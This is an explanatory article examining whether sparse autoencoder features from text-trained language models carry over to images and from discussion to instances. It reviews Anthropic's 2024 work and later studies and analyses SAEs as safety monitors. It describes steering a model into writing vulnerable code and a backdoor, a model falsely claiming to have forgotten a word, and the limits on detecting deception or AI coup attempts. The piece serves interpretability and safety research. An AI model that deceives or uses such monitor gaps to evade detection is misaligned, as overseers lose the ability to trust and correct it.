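# Do sparse autoencoder features learned from text carry over to images, and from discussion of a concept to instances of it?

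## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would count as transfer?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks down the internal activity of a larger one. It turns each snapshot of that activity into a short list of "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a program. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what AI models compute and how, use SAEs mostly on language models, where the features are usually learned from text alone. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported that such features in a model made by the AI company Anthropic also responded to images, and that some responded both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete cases of it. They took this as a tentative reason to hope that interpretability would hold up on inputs unlike those the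 SAE had learned from, and would catch dangerous behaviour that the training text only describes. Whether that hope is justified depends largely on what "responded" means.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each vector, partly using information from earlier tokens, and adds it to that vector. The running total for a token is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model has computed for one token at one layer. In most SAE work, this is the residual stream at that layer.

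We can't read concepts off the individual numbers in an activation. SAEs rest on two hypotheses about how activations represent concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that each concept is a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation reaches along the "bridge" direction, the more strongly the model represents a bridge. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more if they can overlap slightly, and slight overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token. Templeton and colleagues call these hypotheses pragmatically useful but not well tested, and they find it plausible that some concepts occupy a higher-dimensional region rather than a single direction.

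### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock. Write x for an activation and F for the number of features in the SAE's dictionary, typically 10 to 100 times the number of dimensions in x. The encoder computes a strength for each feature i:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i^{enc} \cdot x + b_i^{enc}\right)$$

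The dot product measures how far x reaches along the feature's encoder direction, and the bias b sets a threshold. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, w_i^{dec}$$

Each active feature contributes its decoder direction, scaled by its strength, and the constant vector at the front covers whatever all activations have in common. Training adjusts the directions and biases to make the following quantity small on average over a large body of activations:

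$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert w_i^{dec} \rVert_2 \right]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the strengths of all active features, with each strength multiplied by the length of that feature's decoder direction. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features on every token and explain nothing. The penalty includes the length because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to compensate.

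Templeton and colleagues used these formulas. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features and activated fewer than 300 per token on average. Newer designs change the second term. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two common designs, JumpReLU, which learns activation thresholds, and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features per input.

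For example, the features in Anthropic's largest SAE that activated most strongly on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

The loss has no term for meaning, so a person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the text on which it fires most strongly and describing it. The public website Neuronpedia collects many of these labels. A label is therefore a guess from text examples, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that still needs testing on examples that weren't used to write it. Every feature also has two directions. The encoder direction determines when the feature fires, and the decoder direction is what the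 feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training ties the two together only on the kind of data it used.

### How an image enters a language model

Many vision-language models follow a design called LLaVA, which connects a vision encoder to a language model through a projector. The vision encoder, a network trained on pictures, cuts the image into patches and produces one vector per patch. The projector (or adapter), which can be as simple as a single learned matrix, maps each vector to the length that the language model expects. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, go into the language model in place of word tokens. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026), an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 16 by 16 grid of patches, which gives 256 visual tokens.

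In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used the same design with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They inserted the 256 visual tokens before the user's text and trained only the projector, first on captioned pictures and then on questions with answers, leaving the language model unchanged. From its first layer on, the language model processes visual tokens the same way it processes words, so an SAE trained on its text activations will run on its activations for visual tokens without modification.

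A text-trained SAE can run on visual tokens, but that doesn't mean its output will be sensible. Each word token starts as a vector from a fixed table with one entry per vocabulary item, whereas a projector can output any vector that leads to the right captions and answers. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) classed about 40% of visual tokens as "sink" or "dead", and found that the rest had vector lengths closer to those of activations in the language model's middle layers than to those of its input word vectors. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which adapts text-trained SAEs to vision-language models, gives a related reason for training only on text tokens: learning to reconstruct visual tokens turns the features further towards the region of the space where the projector's outputs lie.

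Visual tokens are thus out of distribution for a text-trained SAE, meaning they are unlike the data it learned from. The loss is averaged over text activations, so it doesn't constrain how the thresholds behave on other inputs. A feature might fire on a visual token because the picture shows its concept, or because the vector is unusually long or overlaps with the encoder direction for some reason that never arises in text. The vision-language model may have been trained on many images, so the mismatch may be only in the SAE.

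### Specificity and sensitivity

A feature can go wrong as a detector by firing when its concept is absent or by staying silent when it is present. Suppose someone labels a feature "security vulnerability" and runs it on 1,000 programs, 100 of which contain one. The counts here are invented:

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability present | 40 | 60 | 100 |
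| Vulnerability absent | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, here 40 of 50 times, or 80%. (Statisticians call this precision and use "specificity" for a different ratio, but the SAE literature follows Anthropic's usage.) Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present, here 40 of 100 times, or 40%, so the feature misses most instances of the concept.

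Most labels come from browsing the examples on which a feature fires, which doesn't show how often the feature fails to fire when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity and said they had found sensitivity harder to quantify. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity at scale in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature fired, had it write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad writing by the language model does not explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know which passages were which, rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for real activating text.

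Roughly 6% of these well-labelled features had poor sensitivity, which is not alarming in itself. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that fired too rarely to yield 15 examples, and these may include features for dangerous behaviour, which is rare in ordinary text. Their new passages also closely imitated the old ones, and a photograph would differ from the old passages much more. One known cause of a feature failing to fire on a relevant input is feature absorption, in which a general feature ("math") stays off because a more specific one ("algebra") fires in its place.

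The usual alternative to detecting a concept with an SAE feature is a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples of the concept. Researchers have to choose the concept and collect the examples before training a probe, whereas an SAE learns its whole dictionary of features without labels.

Steering means adding, removing or clamping a direction in the activations while the model runs, then observing how the output changes. Clamping a feature means holding it at a chosen strength. Steering tests whether the direction affects the output, which you can't establish just by observing when a probe or a feature fires.

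### Four tests of transfer

"The features transfer to images" can mean at least four things, and each asks more of the features than the one before.

1. Reconstruction: the SAE rebuilds visual tokens about as accurately as it rebuilds text. Venhoff and colleagues measure the squared distance between each visual token and its reconstruction, averaged over all visual tokens at a layer.
2. Sparsity: it does so with few features. The measure is the share of the dictionary that is active on a visual token, again averaged, and set beside the share for text.
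3. Matching: the features that fire have labels that fit the picture.
4. Control: changing those features changes the output in the way the labels predict.

An SAE can reconstruct a visual token well without doing so sparsely. When its dictionary is many times larger than the number of dimensions, enough active features can add up to almost any vector, including one unrelated to their concepts. An SAE can also be sparse but reconstruct poorly. If a visual token crosses no feature's threshold, no features are active and the SAE outputs only its constant term. Reconstruction and sparsity therefore have to be judged together, taking the SAE's design into account. A TopK SAE has the same number of active features on every input by construction, so any difficulty in representing visual tokens shows up in the reconstruction error. Squared error also grows with the length of the vector, and visual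 tokens need not be as long as text activations. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* removes this problem by dividing the error by the variance of the activations.

Accurate, sparse reconstruction does not establish that a feature's label is correct. Templeton and colleagues found features that fired strongly on many images regardless of content, and had to filter them out to find the informative ones. A few such features could account for much of the reconstruction without indicating what an image shows. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a stronger reason for caution from text: in several settings, SAEs on language models with randomised weights got aggregate scores similar to those on trained models. Good average scores therefore do not prove that features correspond to anything a model has learned.

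For the matching test, Venhoff and colleagues first discard features that fire on more than 5% of their images or more than 0.5% of the original text. They take the three strongest remaining features across all visual tokens at a layer and ask OpenAI's GPT-4o whether any of the three descriptions strongly matches a concept in the image. The test is lenient because one match is enough, so an image of a dog, a bicycle and a knife passes even if the only match is to the dog. The measure is closer to specificity than to sensitivity, but a safety monitor would need to detect the knife.

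A matching label does not guarantee control either. The encoder direction determines whether a feature fires, but steering uses the decoder direction, and on unfamiliar inputs a feature can fire correctly even if steering with it doesn't have the expected effect. Later layers may also be unaffected by that direction at that token. Kravets and colleagues trained projectors to produce visual tokens that a text-trained SAE can reconstruct, and report that the labels then transfer for all three vision encoders they tested. They also tried to remove an object from the model's description, or swap it for another, by subtracting or adding a decoder direction at the patches that showed the object. With the vision encoder CLIP and Gemma 2 2B, this failed in 78 of 100 removals and 89 of 100 replacements, probably because CLIP spreads information about an object across patches. The visual token that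 most strongly activated an object's feature was inside that object's bounding box only about 20% of the time, so the edits usually missed it.

Control has its own pitfalls. Replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction also deletes whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild, and on visual tokens that may be a lot. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that leaves the unexplained remainder in place, where f′ stands for the new strengths:

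$$x' = x + \sum_i \left(f'_i - f_i(x)\right) w_i^{dec}$$

Adding or subtracting a single direction, as Kravets and colleagues do, has the same advantage. But even a clean edit that works shows only that the direction can change the output. The survey describes a counterexample in which a direction has two parts. One correlates with the concept but doesn't affect the output, while the other affects the output but is normally inactive. Editing along that direction changes the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't otherwise use.

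The tests are ordered by how much each would tell us, but an SAE can pass a later test without passing every earlier one. For example, a single feature can fire on exactly the right photographs while the SAE leaves most of each activation unexplained. That may be enough for someone who wants to detect one concept, but not for someone who needs to be sure that the list of features includes everything important.

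### Discussion, instance, enactment

Anthropic's observation about abstract discussion and concrete cases raises a separate question that doesn't depend on images. A buffer overflow, for example, is an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. An article that explains buffer overflows is discussion, or text about the concept. A short C program might reserve one byte per letter of a string, then copy in both the string and its invisible end marker. That program is an instance, because it contains the flaw without mentioning it. When a model writes such a program for a user who wanted working code, that is enactment, meaning that the model's own behaviour exhibits the concept.

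Reconstruction and sparsity reveal little about transfer from discussion to instances, because the article and the program are both text and an SAE has probably trained on plenty of each. Matching matters more, especially sensitivity. A feature labeled "security vulnerabilities" could fire only on the vocabulary of security writing and get a perfect specificity score, yet miss every flawed program that lacks a comment mentioning the flaw.

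Whether a feature that detects instances of a behaviour also detects enactment depends on the behaviour. A language model computes the activation at each token from that token and those before it, in the same way whether a person supplied them or the model wrote them. A feature that fires on overflows in other people's code should therefore fire on the model's own, once the faulty line is there and the context is similar. That may be nearly good enough for vulnerable code. It is less reliable for lying, because a lie can use the same words as an honest mistake and differ in what the model represents as true. A feature that detects lying has to track that difference, and firing on stories about liars doesn't guarantee that it does. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

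Steering does not measure a feature's sensitivity, which is how reliably it activates when its concept is present. Clamping a feature for unsafe code to five times its highest observed activation led the model to write a program with a buffer overflow. This shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, but testing whether the feature is active when a model writes vulnerable code without clamping requires a different experiment.

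## What did Anthropic report in 2024, and how strong was the evidence?

Both claims about transfer began as side observations in a paper by Templeton and colleagues. They tested whether SAEs would work on a large commercial language model, because Anthropic's earlier SAE paper had used a toy model with a single layer. Anthropic published the new paper on 21 May 2024, and a preprint edition followed in May 2026.

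### One model, three dictionaries

The team studied Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized version of Anthropic's chatbot, which takes images as well as text. They used the version that customers were using, which had already been trained as an assistant. They recorded activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because they expected to find abstract features there. This probably favours transfer, since a feature for the idea of a bridge is more likely to fire on a photograph than a feature for the letters in the word.

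Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning they didn't fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left the largest with about 12 million working features. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so even on text, the features may have left as much as 35% unexplained.

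The SAEs were trained on text similar to part of Sonnet's own training data. That text included no images and none of the "Human/Assistant" dialogues that Anthropic uses to turn a raw language model into an assistant, so the dialogues provide another, milder test of transfer. One feature that fires on dialogue and assistants in ordinary text also fired robustly on Human/Assistant prompts. When the team clamped it to minus two times its maximum, Sonnet answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a person. Templeton and colleagues listed the missing dialogues among the paper's limitations but thought it a good sign that the method worked without them.

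### The image examples

The paper's image evidence consists of examples. The team showed pictures that activated features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They also described two safety-relevant features with what they called interesting behaviour on images:

| Feature | Text on which it fires | Images on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | References to the bridge | The bridge |
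| Backdoor | Discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program | Hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers, jewellery with a concealed USB drive |
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities | People bypassing security measures |

The team had built two search tools, one that lists the features firing on a given image and one that finds the images on which a given feature fires strongly. Results from the two deserve different amounts of trust. The Golden Gate Bridge result came from the first tool. When the team entered a picture of the bridge, the feature already labeled from text as the Golden Gate Bridge came first, after a filtering step, in a ranking drawn from about 12 million working features. The second feature fires on text about places in San Francisco, the third on the city's phone numbers, and the fourth on descriptions of landmarks and nature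 trails. A list so closely related to the picture is very unlikely to arise by chance.

Looking for images that activate a known feature is a more forgiving test, because a person sees the images first and then decides whether they share a theme with the label. The backdoor feature's images all show devices that secretly give someone access or information, but none shows a backdoor in code, which is how the paper describes the feature in its list of safety-relevant features. The feature may stand for something more general, such as covert access, in which case the text label is too narrow. That would be an impressive abstraction, but a security team using the feature to watch for backdoors in code would get alarms about spy cameras. The keylogger advertisements may be weaker evidence of transfer than the other images, since advertisements usually contain words and Sonnet can read text in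 pictures.

### Why Taylor Swift was needed

The bridge feature ranked first only after Templeton and colleagues filtered out features that fire on many images regardless of content. They kept only features that were active on the picture of the bridge and inactive on a picture of Taylor Swift, then ranked those by strength. They did not investigate why the features they were filtering out fire on so many images.

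This is a standard and reasonable way to find a feature for a concept, and the team did the same with text, where the strongest features on a prompt often track punctuation or syntax. But it is weaker evidence of how an SAE would perform as a monitor. A single negative picture removes only the features the two pictures share. If Swift was photographed indoors, for example, a feature for outdoor scenes would pass the filter and look like a feature for bridges. The filter can also remove features that carry real information if both pictures happen to show the same thing.

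The paper gives no count of these indiscriminate features and no estimate of how much of the total activation on an image they account for. Both numbers would matter to someone monitoring a model. If there are only a few such features, that person can list them once and ignore them from then on. But if a feature that detects deception in text also fires on nearly every image, ignoring it on images would mean missing deception there, while keeping it would trigger false alarms on nearly every image.

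### From talk about bugs to bugs

The evidence for the second claim, that features span abstract discussion and concrete cases, is mostly about code. The paper's most thorough case study is of a feature for errors in programs. The team wrote a short Python function with a misspelled variable, "rihgt", and found a feature that fired almost continuously on the misspelling. The feature also fired on the same kind of mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire when "rihgt" appeared in walking directions written in English, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also responded to code errors that weren't typos, firing on a division by zero and on a call to repeat a string minus one times.

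Steering experiments supported the label. When the team gave Sonnet a correct program and clamped the feature to three times its maximum, Sonnet predicted an error message. When they gave it a faulty program and clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum, it predicted the output the program would have produced without the fault. Templeton and colleagues note that they haven't shown the feature covers all errors in code, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds of error.

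Another feature tracked addition. It fired on the name of a function that added two numbers but not on the same name when the function multiplied them. It also fired on a function that performed addition only by calling another function. This is good evidence that some features respond to what code does, not just to the words in it.

Simpler code features carried over less well. The team took features that mark elements of Python syntax and tried them on other languages. Some worked on Java, which resembles Python in many ways, but they did not carry over to more distant languages such as Haskell. Templeton and colleagues guessed that more abstract features would span more languages, but they had found only one concrete example so far, the code-error feature. One example is thin support for a general rule, and the Haskell result shows that a feature can fail to transfer even from one kind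 of text to another.

The examples above cover only different instances of a concept. The paper's main example of a feature that also responds to discussion of a concept is the security-vulnerability feature (the "unsafe code" feature in the table). It fires both on abstract discussion of vulnerabilities and on specific vulnerabilities in code.

The team found the unsafe-code feature by fitting a linear classifier to feature activity on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs and looking for features that distinguished the two groups. They selected it because it fired on instances, and also found that it responded to discussion. Someone hoping to catch a new danger would have to start with a feature known from discussion and find out whether it fires on instances that nobody has collected yet. That search may have a different success rate. The 1-million-feature SAE that contains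 the unsafe-code feature also has a separate feature for the word "vulnerability" in security contexts, and a search that started from articles about security might well have found that one first.

The backdoor feature comes closer to testing whether features carry over from discussion to instances, because the team describes it as firing on discussions of backdoors. When they clamped it, Sonnet wrote a working backdoor, a program that opened a port and sent user input to it. But the program had explanatory comments and variable names like "socket_backdoor", which an attacker would not include. As with the buffer overflow, steering doesn't show whether the feature would fire on a backdoor written to escape notice.

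Only one of the paper's cases involves reading features while the model was saying something untrue of its own accord. The team asked Sonnet to forget a word, and Sonnet replied that it had, although a model of this kind can't delete anything from the conversation it is reading. The team found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before the answer. Clamping it to twice its maximum made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

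The revealing feature was about inner conflict, which counts in favour of SAEs because nobody would have thought to build a detector for that in advance. The result is less encouraging for the idea that a feature labelled with a danger will fire when the danger occurs. The dictionaries contained features for people deceiving others and for people lying about what they had done, but the paper doesn't report whether any of these fired when Sonnet made its false claim.

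### The argument from generalisation to safety

Templeton and colleagues drew the two observations together in a short section near the end of the paper. Their reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. A model can appear safe during training and still be unsafe in deployment, so observing its behaviour beforehand isn't enough.
2. Interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety" that distinguishes the two cases, but only if the analysis still holds on inputs unlike those used to develop it.
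3. Features learned purely from text also respond to images, which are very far from the SAE's training data.
4. Features often respond both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it.
5. So one might hope that, as long as the SAE's training data includes abstract discussion of a safety concern, its features will catch specific instances.

If the conclusion were true, SAEs could help detect AI systems attempting coups. It is hard to train a classifier to do this because nobody has a large collection of real examples. But the paper points out that the text models learn from is full of stories about betrayal and killer robots. An SAE could learn the concept from those stories and then recognise the behaviour the first time it occurred.

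The image result is evidence that an SAE can work outside its own training data, but it is not much evidence about inputs that are also new to the model. Images were new to the SAE but not to Sonnet, so the SAE only had to decode representations that the model had already formed. A troubling input in deployment may be new to the model too, and the model may then have no consistent representation of it for the SAE to decode.

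The gap between the fourth step and the fifth is larger. The SAEs' training text almost certainly included vulnerable code alongside articles about vulnerabilities. A feature learned from both can respond to both without having generalised from one to the other. The fifth step requires a feature learned from discussion alone. One could test this by removing every vulnerable program from the SAE's training data, keeping the discussion, and then running the SAE on vulnerable programs. Templeton and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

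"Catching" specific instances also requires sensitivity and a dictionary that has a feature for the danger. The dictionary may lack one. Even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all. The word "often" in the fourth step is also too vague for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy), which would have to specify how often and for which concepts.

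The team acknowledged most of this. They called the two observations very preliminary and warned readers not to infer too much. They also wrote that many features seem plausibly useful for safety, but that their work doesn't show that any actually are. They explicitly presented the fifth step as a hope, and it's a good research hypothesis.

### What the team did not measure

Anthropic didn't report what fraction of features carry over to images. To measure this, the team could have drawn a random sample of features whose concepts can appear in a picture, collected pictures with and without each concept, and counted how many features fired on the right ones. They used random samples elsewhere, such as when they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons to see which were easier to interpret from text. For images, though, they used hand-picked pictures, mainly from Wikimedia Commons,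 and they say these weren't a random sample. The published examples could have come from an SAE in which most features carry over to images or from one in which 1% do, because even 1% of millions of features would supply far more good examples than a paper could print.

Templeton and colleagues also did not report how well the SAEs reconstructed activations on images, or how many features they used to do so. The 65% of variance explained and the average of fewer than 300 active features are both for text. The steering experiments they showed used text prompts, so they did not test whether changing the bridge feature changes what Sonnet reports seeing in a photograph. The paper therefore gives evidence on matching for a handful of features, but none on the other three tests of transfer, which are reconstruction, sparsity and control.

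The team didn't measure sensitivity for text either. They explained that it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way, and that a feature may stand for something narrower than its label, in which case it should stay inactive on much of the text that fits the label. They did run one basic check. They gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Greek, Korean and Vietnamese, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation every time. That's reassuring about one feature on sentences that name the bridge outright, but it doesn't tell us much about whether, say, a feature for biological weapons would activate on a veiled request for help in making one.

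The team did measure specificity on text carefully. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 (the text is unrelated to the feature's label) to 3 (the label describes the text cleanly). They had picked these features because their meanings were straightforward. Strong activations scored very well and weak ones much worse. The 2024 post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out how common weak activations are. By the paper's own ratings, a typical activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature occurs on text unrelated to the bridge. The post's author estimated by eye that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations are strong enough for the label to fit.

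Templeton and colleagues partly answered this by noting that strong activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They had also seen that setting very weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. I think this is a fair defence of the feature's label, but it doesn't make the feature a reliable detector.

Anyone using a feature as an alarm has to choose how strongly it must activate to trigger the alarm. If the threshold is low, most alarms will be false, but a higher one will miss more real cases. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* illustrates this trade-off with the code-error feature. If features tend to activate more weakly on images than on text, a threshold chosen on text will discard the activations that demonstrate transfer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows images that activate its four example features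 weakly and strongly, but does not report how activation strengths are distributed across a collection of images.

### Claims wider than the evidence

The paper's list of key results drops most of the caution, describing the features as "highly abstract: multilingual, multimodal, and generalizing between concrete and abstract references", without "some" or "often". Anthropic's announcement went further, describing features for a vast range of entities as responding to images of an entity as well as to its name. Two days later, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), Anthropic's post about a public demonstration of the clamped bridge feature, referred to millions of concepts that "activate when the model reads relevant text or sees relevant images". Nothing in the paper supports a figure in the millions for images.

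*EIS XIII* (2024), published the same day as the paper, praised the experiments but singled out the sentence about abstract, multimodal features as overselling what the team had done. It described the evidence as illustrative examples and cherry-picked proofs of concept. Some readers replied that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done, and that finding out whether SAEs work on large models was valuable in itself. Hand-picked examples are enough to show that such features exist, which was not obvious beforehand, but they can't support a statement about the features in general.

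A simple test would have narrowed the gap in the evidence. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and recording how often the feature fires on it. The same test on images would need a few hundred photographs of the bridge and a few hundred of other bridges. But Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers could not run either test on it and had to use open models.

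## Why could a dictionary learned from text work on images at all?

Each attention head and neuron in a language model takes dot products between activations and directions fixed in its weights. Any part of a visual token at right angles to all of those directions can't affect the output, except by changing the vector's length. Training a projector to produce good captions therefore pushes it to move visual tokens along directions that later parts of the model use. If the language model's weights are frozen during this training, it learned all of those directions from text.

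For this reason, Venhoff and colleagues trained only the projector, which had to represent images using directions that Gemma 2 2B already had. A language model that is also trained on images can develop new directions for them, and a text-trained SAE may have no features for those directions.

Freezing the language model doesn't guarantee that its SAE features will work on images, because the projector's training signal passes through the model's heads and neurons but never through the SAE. The projector has to make a picture of a bridge activate whatever the model uses to produce the word "bridge", but the picture will activate the SAE feature labelled "bridge" only if the feature's encoder responds to the same part of the activation as the model does.

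### One matrix between pictures and language

The first clean evidence that frozen models could be connected this way came before SAEs were in common use. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, took GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained a single matrix to turn a vision encoder's output into input vectors for it. They trained the matrix on captioned pictures and changed nothing else. They compared encoders that had learned from different amounts of language:

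| Vision encoder | What it had learned from | Caption score on COCO photographs | Captions naming the right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 54.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet50 | Pictures with category labels | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | Pictures alone | 22.3 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet50, untrained | Nothing | 4.8 | 0.4% |

The caption score, CIDEr-D, rewards informative words that also appear in human-written captions. With CLIP, the single matrix beat the team's own version of MAGMA, which scored 47.5 even though it also tunes the vision encoder and adds trained parts to the language model. A fixed linear map can therefore carry much of the content between picture and text representations, but this doesn't mean that the representations are the same.

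BEIT is the most interesting case because neither it nor GPT-J was trained on pictures paired with text. Its captions usually named the wrong animal, but one similar to the right animal. On average, the most common wrong answer shared 62% of a list of properties, such as claws or stripes, with the right one, about the same as for CLIP's mistakes (59%). However, GPT-J did worse on questions about pictures with BEIT's visual tokens than with no picture, answering 31.7% correctly against 37.0% after four worked examples.

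Merullo and colleagues also trained linear probes directly on the encoders' output and found that BEIT generally represented fine-grained categories less well than the other two. So if an SAE feature for squirrels doesn't activate on a photograph of a squirrel, the reason may be that the vision encoder doesn't distinguish squirrels from rabbits, rather than a flaw in the SAE.

They also point out a complication in judging by captions. A model that recognises a beach may mention somebody building a sandcastle only because text about beaches often mentions sandcastles. An SAE feature for sandcastles would then correctly be inactive on the visual tokens, even though the caption mentions one.

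### Where pictures turn into words

Merullo and colleagues' result leaves open whether the matrix translates pictures into something like words or the language model does this later. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues investigated this with the BEIT version of the same system in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023). They took the visual tokens that the matrix produced for 1,000 photographs, found the five vocabulary items nearest to each token, and scored how well those words fitted the picture. The visual tokens averaged 19.17 and randomly sampled vectors 19.22, so the nearest words fitted no better than chance. Nouns that people had used for the same pictures scored 27.89.

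The translation therefore happens inside GPT-J. To find out where, Schwettmann and colleagues looked for neurons that contributed to the main noun in each caption. They multiplied each neuron's activity on the picture by the gradient of the noun's score, which estimates how much the neuron raised the chance of that noun. They then identified the words that the neuron's output weights promote. For example, one neuron in layer 14 was active on horses and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28.

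These words match the pictures partly because the team selected neurons that promote a noun already describing the picture. Two other tests are more informative. Across 12 kinds of object, the patches where the chosen neurons were most active outlined the object better than those of random neurons from the same layers. Switching off up to 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of GPT-J's neurons of this type, cut the noun's probability by 80% on average, while switching off as many random neurons barely changed it.

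GPT-J learned those neurons from text alone, so this is good evidence that pictures can activate components of a text-only model. It is weaker evidence for SAE features. The experiments show which pictures activate a neuron and which words it promotes, but not that the same neuron is active when the model reads about horses. A text-trained SAE feature gets its label from text, so showing that it carries over to images also requires evidence that the same feature is active on text about the concept.

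The result also suggests that an SAE on an early layer is likely to receive visual tokens before the model has converted them into representations like those it uses for text. Anthropic trained its SAEs on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where features learned from text are more likely to carry over to images.

### What a shift does to a feature

Suppose that a concept produces the activation x when the model reads about it, and x + m when the model sees a picture of it. The vector m is the shift between the two. An SAE feature with encoder direction w and bias b receives the input

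$$w \cdot (x + m) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot m$$

The shift changes the feature's input by w·m, which is zero if the encoder direction is at right angles to the shift. A large positive w·m can make the feature fire on a picture that doesn't contain its concept, and a large negative w·m can keep it from firing on a picture that does.

In an invented example with three dimensions, the first represents bridges, the second boats, and the third something that every image has and no text does. The text activation is (3, 0, 0) and the image activation is (2, 0, 4), so the shift from text to image is (−1, 0, 4). Every bias is −1.

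| Encoder direction w | w·m | Strength on text | Strength on the image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 2 | 1 | Transfers, but more weakly |
| (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 2.4 | 0 | 1.4 | Fires on images regardless of content |
| (0.8, 0, −0.6) | −3.2 | 1.4 | 0 | Misses the image |

On text, the second feature detects boats well, and the third does the same for bridges. Their third coordinates have no effect there, because every text activation has a zero in that position. Training doesn't correct them either, because the update to an encoder direction is a multiple of the activation. If a coordinate is always zero in the data, the corresponding coordinate of w stays at its initial value.

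Training on text removes any third-dimension component from the decoder directions, because on text any contribution to that dimension would be an error. The SAE therefore cannot reconstruct the 4 in the third dimension of the image activation, so its squared error on the image is at least 16 no matter which features fire.

If we rank features by strength on this image, the boat feature comes first, although the picture shows a bridge. A shared shift could also explain the features that Anthropic's team used the picture of Taylor Swift to filter out, though nobody has shown that it does. The same filter works in the example because an image without a bridge, say (0, 0, 4), also gives the boat feature a strength of 1.4, so the filter discards that feature and keeps the first bridge feature. But no filter can recover the second bridge feature, which doesn't fire on either image. A search that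 starts from the features that fire on a picture will therefore always miss this kind of failure.

If m were the same for every image, it would act like a wrong bias, and one could easily correct it by subtracting m from visual tokens or adjusting each feature's threshold. The inactive bridge feature, for example, would need a bias of 2.2 on images instead of −1. A shift that depends on what the picture shows would be harder to correct, and the most detailed evidence on such shifts comes from SAEs trained on a different type of model.

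### Separate directions in joint embedding spaces

CLIP and similar models have two encoders, one for images and one for captions. Training makes the vector for an image, called its embedding, similar to the embedding of its caption. Image embeddings still occupy one region of the space and text embeddings another. This separation is called the modality gap, where a modality is a kind of input, such as text or images. The gap can survive training because training only requires the right caption to be closer to the image than the wrong ones are, and an offset common to all images need not change which caption is closest.

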